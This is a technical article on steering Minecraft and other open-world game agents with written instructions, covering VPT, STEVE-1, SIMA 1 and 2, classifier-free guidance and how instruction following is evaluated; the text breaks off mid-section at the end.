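# Steering game-playing behaviour models with written instructions: control, reliability and failure in open-world games

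## What behaviour foundation models are and what it means to steer them

A behaviour foundation model is a neural network that learns from a large body of recorded behaviour to predict the next action. Developers can then adapt it to many tasks. The recordings may show people playing a video game, operating a robot arm or walking about in a motion-capture suit. As with language models such as GPT-4, "foundation" means that one long, computationally intensive round of training on broad data comes first, followed by adaptations that need less computation. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines these models by their purpose, which is to control agents in changing environments. An agent here is any program that observes its surroundings and acts on them.

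Steering such a model means changing its behaviour by changing the instruction it receives, usually a short sentence such as "chop wood". Researchers often study this in Minecraft because many people play it and post videos of their play online.

The term "behaviour foundation model" also covers a family of reinforcement-learning models that take a reward function, a formula that scores each situation, instead of words. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) prompts one to control a simulated human body, and *BFM-Zero* (2025) extends the approach to a real humanoid robot. The agents discussed below take written instructions.

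### Open-world games and how an agent plays them

An open-world game lets players roam freely and take up objectives in any order. Minecraft, Valheim and No Man's Sky also let players choose many of their own objectives, so they may dig, build, hunt, fight or wander. A chess program has the whole board in view, picks from a few dozen legal moves, and can work out from the rules who has won. By contrast, a Minecraft player sees only what lies ahead, can press any combination of keys many times a second, and can't tell from the rules who has won, because the game sets no single goal.

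Most useful items in Minecraft also depend on other items. For example, a player needs a wooden pickaxe before mining stone. To make one from nothing, the player first hits a tree until it yields logs. One log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. Four more planks make a crafting table, which the player has to place on the ground and open. At the table, three planks and two sticks make the pickaxe. These quantities come from *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a test of social reasoning among Minecraft agents, and they add up to nine planks, which takes three logs. The total is easy to get wrong. In an example from *BAR* (2025), a paper on agents that plan backwards from a goal, the plan includes only two logs. Those make eight planks, of which the sticks use two and the table four, so the player is one plank short for the pickaxe and has to collect another log.

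*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that practised human players take a median of 1.2 minutes, or about 1,390 actions, to get from an empty inventory to wooden tools. A diamond pickaxe, which comes much later in the same crafting sequence, takes more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

The count is so high because VPT, the model that Baker and colleagues built at OpenAI, plays through the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does. Twenty times a second it receives a 128-by-128-pixel image of the game, covering a 70-degree field of view. It gets no map, no list of nearby objects, and no record of what it carries beyond the icons on the screen. It acts by pressing keys and mouse buttons and moving the mouse. For example, it presses W to walk forward, clicks the left button to strike, and moves the mouse to turn the head or, inside a menu, to drag planks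 into the right slots. After the researchers ruled out keys that cancel each other, 8,461 combinations remained for each step, along with 121 possible mouse movements.

Even small tasks take many steps at this resolution. To collect one log, a player already facing the tree must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. A program that had a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step would succeed about once in 2⁶⁰ tries, or roughly once in a billion billion.

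Other agents avoid all this by issuing software commands. In *SoMi-ToM*, a single command collects three oak logs, and ready-made code handles the walking and striking. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, warn that the two kinds of interface support different claims about control. Success with commands is mostly evidence about planning. An agent using a keyboard and mouse may correctly plan to get wood before the tool, but still fail to recognise the tree, reach it or notice that it has finished.

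### Learning to act from recordings

A policy is the part of an agent that maps its observations, and any instruction, to actions. One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries different actions and training reinforces those that earned a reward. If the odds of earning a reward are like one in 2⁶⁰, the agent may never earn its first. When Baker and colleagues tried reinforcement learning from scratch, their agent never learned to collect logs reliably.

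Imitation learning starts from recordings of people instead. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the network receives the frames up to some moment and assigns a probability to every possible next action. Training adjusts the network to make the action the person took more probable, so nobody has to define success. But training also requires a record of which keys the person pressed, and internet videos show only the screen.

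VPT gets round this with two networks. Baker and colleagues first paid contractors to play Minecraft while software logged their keyboard and mouse input, which gave them 1,962 hours of labelled play. They used this data to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting the action from earlier frames alone, which requires anticipating what the player is about to do. For example, if a block cracks in the next few frames, the player was holding the attack button. On recordings kept out of training, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right.

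The researchers then searched the web for Minecraft videos, found about 270,000 hours, and filtered out other game modes and pictures cluttered with logos or webcams. About 70,000 hours survived. The inverse dynamics model filled in the missing actions, and a second network of about half a billion parameters learned to predict them from the past alone. In symbols, training minimised the sum over all time steps of

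−log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where π is the policy, aₜ the inferred action at step t, and o₁ to oₜ the frames up to that step.

A model trained by imitation copies whatever is in its data, and sometimes exaggerates it. Human players do nothing in about 35% of frames, while they think or wait. Early versions of the cloned model did nothing in as many as 95% of frames, so the team had to delete idle frames from the training set.

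Without further training, the finished model chops trees, makes planks, hunts animals, swims, raids village chests, and climbs by jumping and placing blocks under its feet. It builds 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. This low rate understates what the model had learned. After fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on a narrower set of recordings) on contractors building houses, it made 213 times as many crafting tables and went on to make stone tools. The stone tools also depended on the earlier training, because the same fine-tuning produced them only in the model that had seen the full 70,000 hours. Fine-tuning on early-game videos followed by reinforcement learning produced a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people with the same goal.

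### Why such a model has no place for a request

The policy π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) responds only to observations, so it has no separate input for a request. When the model is in front of a tree, it samples from what players tend to do there, which is its default behaviour. Baker and colleagues write that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks", although their preliminary test with text made the model weakly steerable. Fine-tuning can make it better at building houses, but this replaces one fixed tendency with another, and a user cannot switch between them during a game.

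Later models have the same problem. *Lumine* (2025), which describes an agent for 3D open worlds, reports that the version without instructions readily engaged nearby objects, characters and enemies but struggled with tasks that required breaking its "behavioral inertia", such as walking to a particular place. *Lumine* added written instructions to overcome this. Among the recent multi-game agents that Luo and colleagues review, the SIMA family follows instructions, but NitroGen takes no language input.

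Adding an input for text changes the policy to π(a | o, l), with l for the language instruction. Whether the instruction then does anything is a separate matter. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, split the probability of an action into two factors:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The first factor is how common the action is in a scene like this one, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. If each scene in training nearly always came with the same task, the scene alone predicts the action. The second factor then adds almost nothing, and the network can reach a low error while ignoring the instruction.

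Fang and colleagues found this in robot arms. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of a standard set of tabletop tasks with instructions and 69.1% without them. In the one group of tasks where the scene stays the same and only the words reveal the goal, removing the instructions cut success from 97.9% to 10.0%. So the model could use language but mostly didn't need to on the standard tasks. *LangForce* (2026) reports a narrower gap on a different set of 24 tasks, with 47.8% success for a model given instructions and 44.6% for one trained on images alone. These percentages may not carry over to games, because tabletop scenes are more repetitive than an open world, where a single view may lead to a dozen activities. The mechanism could carry over, since it only requires recordings in which the picture usually reveals the next action.

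### Four things inside one success score

Suppose an agent stands between a tree and a lake. When a user types "chop wood", the agent chops wood in nine attempts out of ten, and a benchmark would record 90%. When the user resets the game to the same spot and types "swim", the agent still chops wood in nine attempts out of ten. The instruction made no difference to how often the agent chopped wood (90% minus 90% is zero), so the benchmark figure, though accurate, measured only its skill at chopping.

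That skill is an example of **capability**, which is whether an agent can do something at all. **Controllability** is how far changing the instruction changes the behaviour as intended from the same starting situation, and the agent here has none. **Reliability** is how consistently an agent carries out the same instruction across repeated attempts, starting situations and wordings. **Interpretation** is whether the agent's behaviour matches what the user meant by the words.

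Capability and controllability are the hardest to tell apart, because an agent that fails to swim when asked may be unable to swim or may not be responding to the request. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of the skill from outside the requested task. VPT swims without being asked, so an agent built on VPT that does not swim on request probably still has the skill.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, give the split a formal shape, working with image generators and language models. They measure how far the result a user obtains falls short of the best conceivable result, and divide the shortfall in two:

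(best conceivable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user got)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. If perfect swimming scores 1, the agent's best swimming scores 0.8, and it scores 0 when asked to swim, then 0.2 of the loss comes from missing skill and 0.8 from missing control. To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues asked people to reproduce pictures with the same image generator that had made them. Other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, even though the generator could clearly produce the pictures.

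Steerability in their sense differs slightly from controllability. They point out that a model that can produce only one output has no steerability gap, because the user always gets the best it can produce. An agent that could only chop wood would therefore have no steerability gap, but its controllability would be zero. Detecting this requires comparing its behaviour under two different instructions.

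The robot experiments contain failures of both kinds. Fang and colleagues gave the arm new but feasible tasks in familiar scenes, and scored separately whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the arm finished the job. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of attempts and instead carried out the old task that training had tied to that scene in 78.6%, which closely matches the wood-chopper example. Another model, π₀, touched the correct object in 70.9% of attempts on one group of tasks but completed only 34.4%, so it often followed the instruction but lacked the skill to finish. On the same group, removing the old task's object from the table raised average success across three models from 20% to 40%, with the instructions unchanged. Some of that gain may come from a less cluttered table. The rest is ability the models already had but did not use while the familiar object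 was in view.

An agent can be highly reliable without being controllable at all, like the imaginary agent that consistently chops wood. It can also be unreliable at a task it is clearly capable of, as VPT is at making a diamond pickaxe, which it did in one game out of forty. Results can also change with the wording of a request, even when the user means the same thing. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) found in *STEVE-1* that their instruction-following version of VPT collected an average of 9.2 blocks of dirt when the prompt was "get dirt" and 26.7 when the prompt repeated the request in five different ways.

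In an error of interpretation, the instruction changes the agent's behaviour, but in the wrong way. Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 confused swimming with going underwater. The measurement may explain part of that confusion, since the same network encoded the agent's goals and measured how close it came to them. But an agent that dives when told to swim is responding to the instruction, unlike the wood-chopper, and a test that counts only successful swims gives both of them zero.

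## How a written instruction becomes keyboard and mouse actions

Adding a text input to a policy is only a small part of the engineering. A neural network computes with numbers, so "chop wood" has to be converted into numbers, those numbers have to enter the network somewhere, and training has to make the actions depend on them. STEVE-1, the instruction-following version of VPT, turns the sentence into a description of what success would look like on screen. Google DeepMind's SIMA 1 feeds the encoded words directly to a network that chooses actions. Its successor, SIMA 2, is a language model that writes its key presses as text. These design choices affect which parts of an instruction can influence the actions.

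### STEVE-1: from words to a picture of the outcome

One could train an agent on recordings that people have labelled with instructions, but labelling thousands of hours of play is expensive. Lifshitz and colleagues avoided most of this labelling by using MineCLIP, a network that already connected Minecraft words with Minecraft footage. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced MineCLIP to score how well an agent was doing at a task.

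One half of MineCLIP turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns 16 frames of video into a vector of the same length. Fan and colleagues trained it on 640,000 snippets of narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, each paired with the words the narrator spoke at the time. Training pulls the two vectors of a true pair together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. Afterwards, the angle between a text vector and a video vector measures how well the words fit the footage. Training on Minecraft footage was necessary, because agents rewarded using the original CLIP, a similar model for ordinary images and captions, never succeeded at hunting or fighting. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's creatures look too unlike real ones.

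Lifshitz and colleagues fine-tuned VPT to pursue goals in the form of MineCLIP video vectors. The change to the network is small. VPT first converts each frame into a vector x. STEVE-1 multiplies the goal vector z by a learned matrix W, adds a learned offset b, and adds the result to x:

x → x + Wz + b

Every frame that reaches the action-predicting layers therefore carries the goal with it.

To learn what the goal means, the network needs recordings with goals attached. Ordinary recordings have none, but they do show what the player ended up doing. Hindsight relabelling treats that outcome as if it had been the goal all along. STEVE-1 uses a "packed" version, which works like this:

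1. Take a stretch of 640 steps, or 32 seconds of play.
2. Jump ahead by a random number of steps between 15 and 200. Suppose the jump lands on step 120, where the player is breaking a log.
3. Compute the MineCLIP vector of the 16 frames that end there, and attach it as the goal to all the steps leading up to it.
4. Jump again from step 120, and repeat until the stretch runs out.

The network then learns to predict each action from the frames so far and the attached goals. This is VPT's training objective with the goals added. Because one stretch contains several goals, training also covers switching from one goal to another, which the network must do when a user types a new instruction.

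The fine-tuning data came to 54 million frames, about a month of play. OpenAI's contractors supplied 39 million of them. Various VPT models generated the other 15 million, while a program switched between models at random moments and occasionally turned the agent to face a new direction. Lifshitz and colleagues say that these interruptions made the agent more steerable. A person who is chopping a tree usually goes on chopping it, so the earlier frames already predict the next action and the goal adds little. After a random switch, the earlier frames predict the next action less well, so the goal is more useful to the network.

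MineCLIP's text encoder turns a user's sentence into a vector, but the policy was trained only on video vectors, and the text vector for an activity differs from a video vector for it. A second, much smaller network called the prior translates between them by sampling a video vector that could plausibly go with the text vector. To train it, Lifshitz and colleagues labelled 2,000 clips by hand, totalling less than half an hour of video. They then had GPT-3.5 write 8,000 more instructions and used MineCLIP to find the five best-matching clips for each of the 10,000 instructions.

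Many of the clips found this way showed a player hitting a block but not yet breaking it. When given such a clip as its goal, STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks, which was consistent with the clip but not what the researchers intended. They fixed the problem by taking each clip from eight frames later.

The computation for all this cost about $60, since VPT and MineCLIP had already done the expensive learning.

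### What can go missing on the way

Lifshitz and colleagues write the whole arrangement as a product:

p(behaviour | text) = p(goal | text) × p(behaviour | goal)

The prior supplies the first factor and the policy supplies the second. Strictly, the right-hand side should be summed over every possible goal, but in practice the agent samples one goal and acts on it. The product assumes that once the goal is fixed, the actions don't depend any further on the instruction. The policy never receives the words, so it can't use anything in the instruction that the goal vector leaves out.

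The goal can omit much of the written instruction. It represents only 16 frames, which is less than a second of play, so a two-step instruction such as "Get dirt, then build a tower" needs two goals. "Chop the tree but leave the sheep alone" has no obvious visual equivalent, because footage of a player leaving a sheep alone looks like any other footage with a sheep in it. The prior also doesn't receive the current view as input, so it produces the same range of goals in a forest and in a desert. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest adding that input.

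A visual prompt can also lead to behaviour that nobody asked for. The clip used to prompt tower building showed a tower of wooden logs, and STEVE-1 sometimes collected logs before building.

The second factor, the policy, can fail even when it receives the right goal. It may lack the skill to reach the goal, particularly if doing so takes more than 200 steps (ten seconds), because the relabelled data contains no goals more distant than that. It may do something similar instead: after a clip of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 may run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. It may also continue its default behaviour.

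Because the two parts are separate, a researcher can skip the prior and give the policy a video clip directly. STEVE-1 often did better this way than with text. This suggests that the prior loses some of the instruction's meaning when it translates the text, but a clip also specifies a request more exactly than a short phrase does, so the prior may not be responsible for the whole difference.

### Turning up the instruction: classifier-free guidance

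Even after this training, STEVE-1 often behaved as VPT would have, regardless of its goal. To counter this, Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed classifier-free guidance from image generators. This method leaves the trained network unchanged. At each step, the agent computes its scores for every action twice, once with the goal and once without it, and exaggerates the difference.

The formula follows from the split that Fang and colleagues use for robot arms, with the goal z in place of the instruction:

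P(a | o, z) ∝ P(a | o) · P(z | a, o)

If the first factor (habit) is drowning out the second (fit with the goal), one remedy is to count the second more than once, by raising it to the power 1 + λ, where λ is a number the user chooses. The network doesn't output the second factor, but rearranging the line above shows that it is proportional to P(a | o, z) / P(a | o). Substituting this gives

P_guided(a) ∝ P(a | o) · [P(a | o, z) / P(a | o)]^(1+λ) = P(a | o, z)^(1+λ) / P(a | o)^λ

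Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiplications. Networks like VPT output logits, which are raw scores that equal the log-probabilities up to a constant shared by all actions. The constant makes no difference to the final probabilities, so the rule becomes

guided logits = (1 + λ) × conditional logits − λ × unconditional logits

where "conditional" means with the goal and "unconditional" means without it. When λ is 0, this is the ordinary policy. A single network can provide both sets of scores because the goal was missing from a random 10% of its training examples, which taught it to act without one.

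Suppose the agent faces a tree, the user types "get dirt", and the agent can only chop the tree or dig the ground. Without an instruction, chopping scores 2 and digging scores 0 (all numbers here are invented). With the instruction, the scores change only a little, to 1.75 and 0.25.

| | Score for chopping | Score for digging | Probability of digging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.00 | 0.00 | 12% |
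| Instruction, λ = 0 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 18% |
| Instruction, λ = 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Instruction, λ = 6 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 82% |

In the last row, the score for chopping is 7 × 1.75 − 6 × 2 = 0.25, and the score for digging is 7 × 0.25 − 6 × 0 = 1.75. The agent now digs most of the time, even though the instruction by itself raised the chance of digging by only six percentage points.

The same arithmetic shows when guidance fails. Habit gives chopping a lead of 2 points, and the instruction cuts that lead by 0.5. Guidance multiplies the cut by 1 + λ, so digging comes out ahead once (1 + λ) × 0.5 exceeds 2, which happens when λ passes 3. If the instruction had not cut the lead, no value of λ would help. Guidance can only amplify the effect the instruction already has on the scores, even when that effect favours the wrong action. It also magnifies accidental differences between the two sets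 of scores, which may be why STEVE-1 collected the most wood and dirt with λ between about 5 and 7, and less at higher values.

### SIMA 1: words straight into the action network

STEVE-1 depends on VPT and MineCLIP, which exist only for Minecraft. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent), an agent meant to work in any 3D world. Google DeepMind trained it in more than ten, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3.

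SIMA passes images of the game through two pretrained networks, SPARC and Phenaki. SPARC was trained to match images with text in fine detail, and Phenaki to predict video. The team trained both further on footage from the games. A language encoder processes the instruction, and a set of transformers (the type of network behind most language models) combines the images, the encoded instruction and a memory of what has happened so far. A policy network takes the result and outputs the next eight keyboard-and-mouse actions. SIMA is trained by behavioural cloning, as VPT was, and also to predict whether the goal has been completed.

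The games keep running while the agent computes. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore trained it to predict actions for a moment slightly after the image it receives, so that the key press still fits the situation when it arrives.

SIMA 1 uses no intermediate picture. The encoded words reach the layers that help choose the action, so "leave the sheep alone" could in principle have an effect. In practice, it can do so only if the model learned that effect from its training data, and SIMA 1 learned language from scratch. *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team's technical report on the next version, states that this limited SIMA 1 to the vocabulary of its annotated gameplay. STEVE-1 has roughly the opposite problem. It inherits a wide vocabulary from MineCLIP but reduces every sentence to the equivalent of a very short clip.

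Abi Raad and colleagues mostly limited the training to instructions that take less than about ten seconds, such as "go to your ship" or "cut the potato". Anything longer needs a person or another program to supply a sequence of them. They also used guidance, in the form

π(image, language) + λ × [π(image, language) − π(image, no language)]

which multiplies out to the same formula as STEVE-1's.

### Why the order of instruction and action matters

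SIMA 1's recordings were matched with instructions in two ways. Some players played alone and freely, and descriptions of their play were added afterwards. Others worked in pairs, in which a "setter" watched the screen and gave instructions to a "solver", who held the controls. *SIMA 2* also uses both methods and calls the paired version "more causally correct" because the instruction always comes before the action.

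Both methods pair text with actions, but they differ in whether a network needs the text to predict the actions. Suppose a lone player in Valheim sees a raspberry bush beside the path, picks the berries and later writes "pick raspberries" to describe it. A network trained on many such recordings can predict the action from the image of the bush without using the text. Now suppose a setter sees the same bush and asks the solver for the stone behind it. The solver walks past the berries, and the network can predict that only from the instruction.

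Descriptions written afterwards can also present an accidental outcome as something the player intended. If a player wanders over a hill and comes across a village, the label may read "go to the village", although the player didn't know it was there. The network then learns to wander aimlessly when given that instruction. All of STEVE-1's relabelled goals carry this risk, because each comes from an outcome.

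In statistical terms, a user who types an instruction is intervening. The user needs to know how likely the agent is to take action a if given instruction l in situation o, sometimes written P(a | o, do(l)). Descriptions added afterwards show only how actions and words go together, P(a | o, l). The two probabilities can differ when something else, such as the bush, influences both the actions and the words. Live instructions bring the probabilities closer but don't make them equal, because the person giving the instructions is looking at the same screen and will often ask for whatever is in view.

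However, playing alone produces more varied and natural behaviour, which is presumably why the team kept collecting solo data.

### SIMA 2: a language model that writes its key presses

Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (13 November 2025) presents the new agent as "an interactive gaming companion" instead of an instruction-follower. The agent is now a language model. The team fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller models in Google's Gemini family, on gameplay. This makes SIMA 2 a vision-language-action model, which is a model pretrained on images and text and then trained to output actions as well.

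At each turn the model receives the instruction, recent frames of the game, and a history that includes earlier instructions and its own earlier output. It replies with text in a fixed format, which an ordinary program converts into key presses (from 96 possible keys), mouse clicks and mouse movements. The reply can also contain dialogue, which goes to the user, and internal reasoning, which stays in the history and can influence what the model writes next.

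For example, a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato. The model wrote that this must mean the red house down the street on the right, and went there. SIMA 1 could have done this only if someone had annotated gameplay in similar words, whereas SIMA 2 had learned from Gemini's pretraining that ripe tomatoes are red. SIMA 2 can also follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although its gameplay data was entirely in English. The team mixed the gameplay data with some of Gemini's original training data so that fine-tuning would not weaken these abilities.

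All this helps the agent understand an instruction, but a large model, like a small one, can still learn to ignore the instruction and act only on the scene. Two other parts of the training affect whether this happens.

The first is what the team calls bridge data. Recordings of human play contain key presses but no record of what the player was thinking, so the model had no examples of reasoning and acting together. The team chose a fairly small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, write reasoning and dialogue to go with them. The added text had to match what was on screen and what the player did next. Some examples show the agent correcting a mistake or following several instructions in a row. Others include moments when the agent does nothing after completing a task, so that it learns to stop.

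The reasoning in these examples is another description added after the fact, written by Gemini Pro once the human player had acted. When SIMA 2 runs, it can write its reasoning before its key presses, so the key presses can depend on the reasoning. The format alone doesn't show whether they do, so this has to be tested.

The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the result rather than on matching a person's key presses. Each task consists of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checks whether the agent succeeded. To collect most of the tasks, the team placed contractors in random game states and asked them to explore and suggest several things a player could do from there. It dropped any task that a person couldn't finish within the time limit.

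Assigning several tasks to each starting point helps with control because an agent can't earn full reward without using the instruction. For example, if the same saved state comes with "chop the tree" on one attempt and "go to the lake" on another, an agent that always chops the tree will fail half the time. The team also added rewards to some tasks specifically to improve instruction following and controllability. Of the training methods so far, this one comes closest to penalising an agent for ignoring its instruction.

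### Is there a fourth design?

Several agents from 2026 follow SIMA 2's general plan. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) trains an openly available vision-language model to write mouse movements and key presses as text, in a format adapted from *Lumine*. The demonstrations come from scripts that play automatically generated games with access to the game's internal state. Each task has its instruction before the script starts to play, as in SIMA's paired recordings, and a program can detect when a player reaches the wrong target. *Apprentice* (2026) puts the instruction into a template, after the game's name and before its rules and controls, and sends this to the model with the current screenshot and a list of the keys it is holding down.

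The agent in *GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a world action model, which learns to predict the game's next frames and the next actions together. *Player-1* (2026) sorts research on game-playing agents into planning systems, learned visual policies and vision-language-action models, and reinforcement learning for self-improvement. GameWAM doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

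GameWAM starts from Wan2.2, a model with five billion parameters that generates video from text and images. A video model is a useful starting point because it has already learned how words relate to movement, such as what digging looks like, while an image-text model may have learned only what a shovel looks like. A fixed text encoder processes the instruction. One branch of the network learns to predict the coming frames, and a smaller branch learns to predict the next 16 actions. The agent carries out eight of them, looks at the screen again and makes a new prediction.

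*SWAM* (2026) applies the same idea to robots and splits the problem in two, much like STEVE-1. The model first predicts how the scene will change given the instruction, then predicts the actions given that change. Unlike STEVE-1, it also uses the instruction in the second step, so a detail missing from the predicted video may still affect the actions.

GameWAM connects video prediction to action more loosely. Its action branch never receives the predicted frames, and the agent saves computation by not generating them during play. Video prediction matters only in training, where it helps shape how the network encodes the frames it has already received. During play, the instruction goes to an action network with no intermediate picture of the outcome, much as in SIMA 1, which also used the internal representations of a video-prediction model. GameWAM is therefore a fourth design only in how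 it is trained. The video training seems to help, since average success on 30 Minecraft tasks fell from 50.7% to 35.7% without it. But this measures how often the agent finished its tasks, and the gain could come from better skills without any better response to the instructions.

Most of GameWAM's training samples also use hindsight instructions, which describe something a player has already done. Guo and colleagues used software to find events in VPT's recordings, such as mining a block or crafting an item. They cut out the 96 frames around each event, most of them from before it, and paired each clip with the matching instruction. These clips make up 80% of the training samples.

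GameWAM's design also allows random noise to interfere with the instruction, because the model produces actions by refining such noise in ten steps. Guo and colleagues found that when they reused the same noise throughout a game, the agent sometimes kept turning in one direction and spun on the spot, in bad cases completing almost nothing. They then held the agent's view, history and state fixed and replaced only the slowly varying part of the noise. In 94.8% of trials, the camera's overall horizontal turn followed the replacement. Drawing fresh noise for each new plan largely stops the spinning because the biases no longer add up, but each plan remains just as sensitive to its starting noise.

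## How instruction following is scored

To score an agent on "collect raspberries", researchers need a definition of success and a way to detect it. Commercial video games don't record whether a player followed a written instruction, and some natural instructions correspond to nothing in the game's data. Abi Raad and colleagues, who scored SIMA 1 in such games, give the example "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot".

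Success alone also doesn't show that the agent used the instruction, so researchers have to design tests that it can't pass by habit.

### Scores from recordings and still images

The test that takes the fewest resources uses recorded human play instead of a running game. Researchers keep some recordings out of training and compute the probability the agent assigns to each action the person took. Abi Raad and colleagues found that, beyond the most basic skills, this probability correlated weakly at best with how well SIMA 1 performed, even though training by imitation raises it. They add that earlier work, including the work on VPT, had found the same.

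One likely reason is that the measure counts every moment equally. Suppose a player walks across a field for 95 steps and then spends five steps turning towards the bush named in the instruction. An agent that predicts the walking well and the turn badly gets a good average, but in a real game it would walk past the bush. The agent's mistakes also have no effect in a recording, where the next frame always shows what the person did, whereas in a running game a wrong turn changes what the agent sees afterwards.

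Abi Raad and colleagues also gave the agent a still image with an instruction such as "jump" and checked which keys it pressed. This test was a useful early signal, but it did not reliably predict success on longer tasks.

### Detecting success in a running game

Where researchers have access to a game's internal variables, a program can check directly whether the agent has completed a task, such as lifting a cube or chopping carrots. Google DeepMind's research environments and the research version of Minecraft both allow this. To evaluate STEVE-1, Lifshitz and colleagues recorded the largest number of logs, seeds and dirt blocks in the agent's inventory at any point in an episode, and the farthest the agent got from its starting point.

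These figures are exact, but they may only loosely reflect whether the agent followed the instruction. An agent that gathers ten logs and then throws them away still scores ten. Distance travelled is also a poor test of obedience, because VPT runs around and explores by default, and an agent built on it will do the same whatever the user types.

Most commercial games don't expose their internal state, but some display a message when the player collects a resource or enters an area. Abi Raad and colleagues used text-recognition software to detect these messages in No Man's Sky and Valheim. This method takes little effort and doesn't depend on a rater's judgment. However, it only works for events that trigger a message, and a message about collecting wood appears whether or not the agent was told to collect it.

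For SIMA 2, Google DeepMind also wrote scoring rules based on pixel colours and the agent's key presses. Each rule has to be written by hand, but can then score any number of attempts. A key press shows only what the agent tried to do, so an agent stuck under a low ceiling can pass a rule for "jump" that checks for the jump key. A rule based on colour can respond to something else of the same colour.

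Rules like these need checking against human judgement. *MineExplorer* (2026), a test of exploration in Minecraft, compared its automatic scores with the decisions of people who watched videos of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged whether it had reached each milestone.

### Human raters and the BASALT competitions

Human raters can judge from a video whether almost any instruction was followed, but they are slow and expensive. Abi Raad and colleagues used raters who had played the game for at least 16 hours, and typically collected five ratings of each video because one rater can be wrong. They chose tasks by combining common English verbs with verbs that came up during play, and the tasks range from "turn left" to "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay".

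Some tasks have no clear point of success, even for an expert. The MineRL BASALT competitions focused on these "fuzzy" tasks in Minecraft. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) explains that the organisers deliberately designed tasks without reward functions, unlike those of their sister competition, MineRL Diamond. A program can detect a diamond, but it is hard to write one that recognises a good-looking house.

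BASALT's answer was to compare agents in pairs. A person watches two agents attempt the same task and picks the better one, and a rating system turns many such choices into a ranking. The 2022 competition, which *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes, used TrueSkill, a system for rating game players. TrueSkill gives each agent an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

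Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

where β is how much an agent's performance varies from one attempt to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Two agents with equal estimates each have a 50% chance. After each comparison, the system raises the winner's estimate, lowers the loser's, and becomes more certain about both.

Comparing two videos is easier than giving one a mark out of ten, but the resulting ranking is relative, so an agent that ignores the task can still come first if the others ignore it too. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset of BASALT demonstrations and evaluations, adds some of the missing detail by including answers to questions about subgoals and qualities such as how human the behaviour looks.

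### Distance to a goal

Lifshitz and colleagues wanted to score STEVE-1 on tasks that were hard to check with a program, so they used MineCLIP, the network that converts text and short clips into comparable vectors. If g is the vector for the goal and vₜ is the vector for the 16 frames ending at step t, the score is

minimum over t of [1 − cos(g, vₜ)]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A low score means that at some moment the agent's view resembled the goal.

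The formula keeps only the best moment, so less than a second of accidental resemblance is enough for a good score. MineCLIP also encodes the agent's goals, so the score may miss errors that it shares with the agent. Lifshitz and colleagues tested eleven goals and found that episodes came closest to a goal when the agent had been given that goal. The exceptions were that STEVE-1 confused digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater.

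A later comparison with human ratings casts more doubt on MineCLIP as a scorer. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) had experienced players choose the better of two videos of the same task, then tested whether MineCLIP gave that video the higher score. They measured agreement using F1, which combines the share of a scorer's picks that were right with the share of right answers it found, on a scale up to 100. MineCLIP got 73 on mining tasks, but 11 on survival tasks and 0 on exploration. It may do well on mining because a clip of under a second can show a block breaking, whereas exploration takes much longer to recognise.

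### Rules that make the instruction matter

All of these methods detect whether something happened, but the agent may not have needed the instruction to do it. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of an agent in a kitchen with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, which is told to "cut the carrot on the cutting board". The agent could work out the task from the objects alone. They therefore recommend starting states that allow several activities, and ideally several instructions for the same state, as in SIMA 2's reinforcement learning.

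Their research environments also contain distractors, which are objects the agent should leave alone. When the instruction is "lift the green cube", touching a distractor ends the attempt as a failure, even if the agent would have lifted the green cube later. Without this rule, an agent could pass by picking up everything in the room. However, an agent that understands the instruction also fails if it bumps into the wrong object.

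Another test switches the agent to a different goal while it is still pursuing the first. This is hard because the agent's recent frames all point to the old goal, and only the instruction indicates the new one.

Abi Raad and colleagues told human raters scoring videos to fail any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. For example, an agent that chops a tree on its way to the lake fails "go to the lake". Raters still have to decide what is irrelevant, and a detour around a rock can look like wandering.

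Google DeepMind made the tests stricter for SIMA 2:

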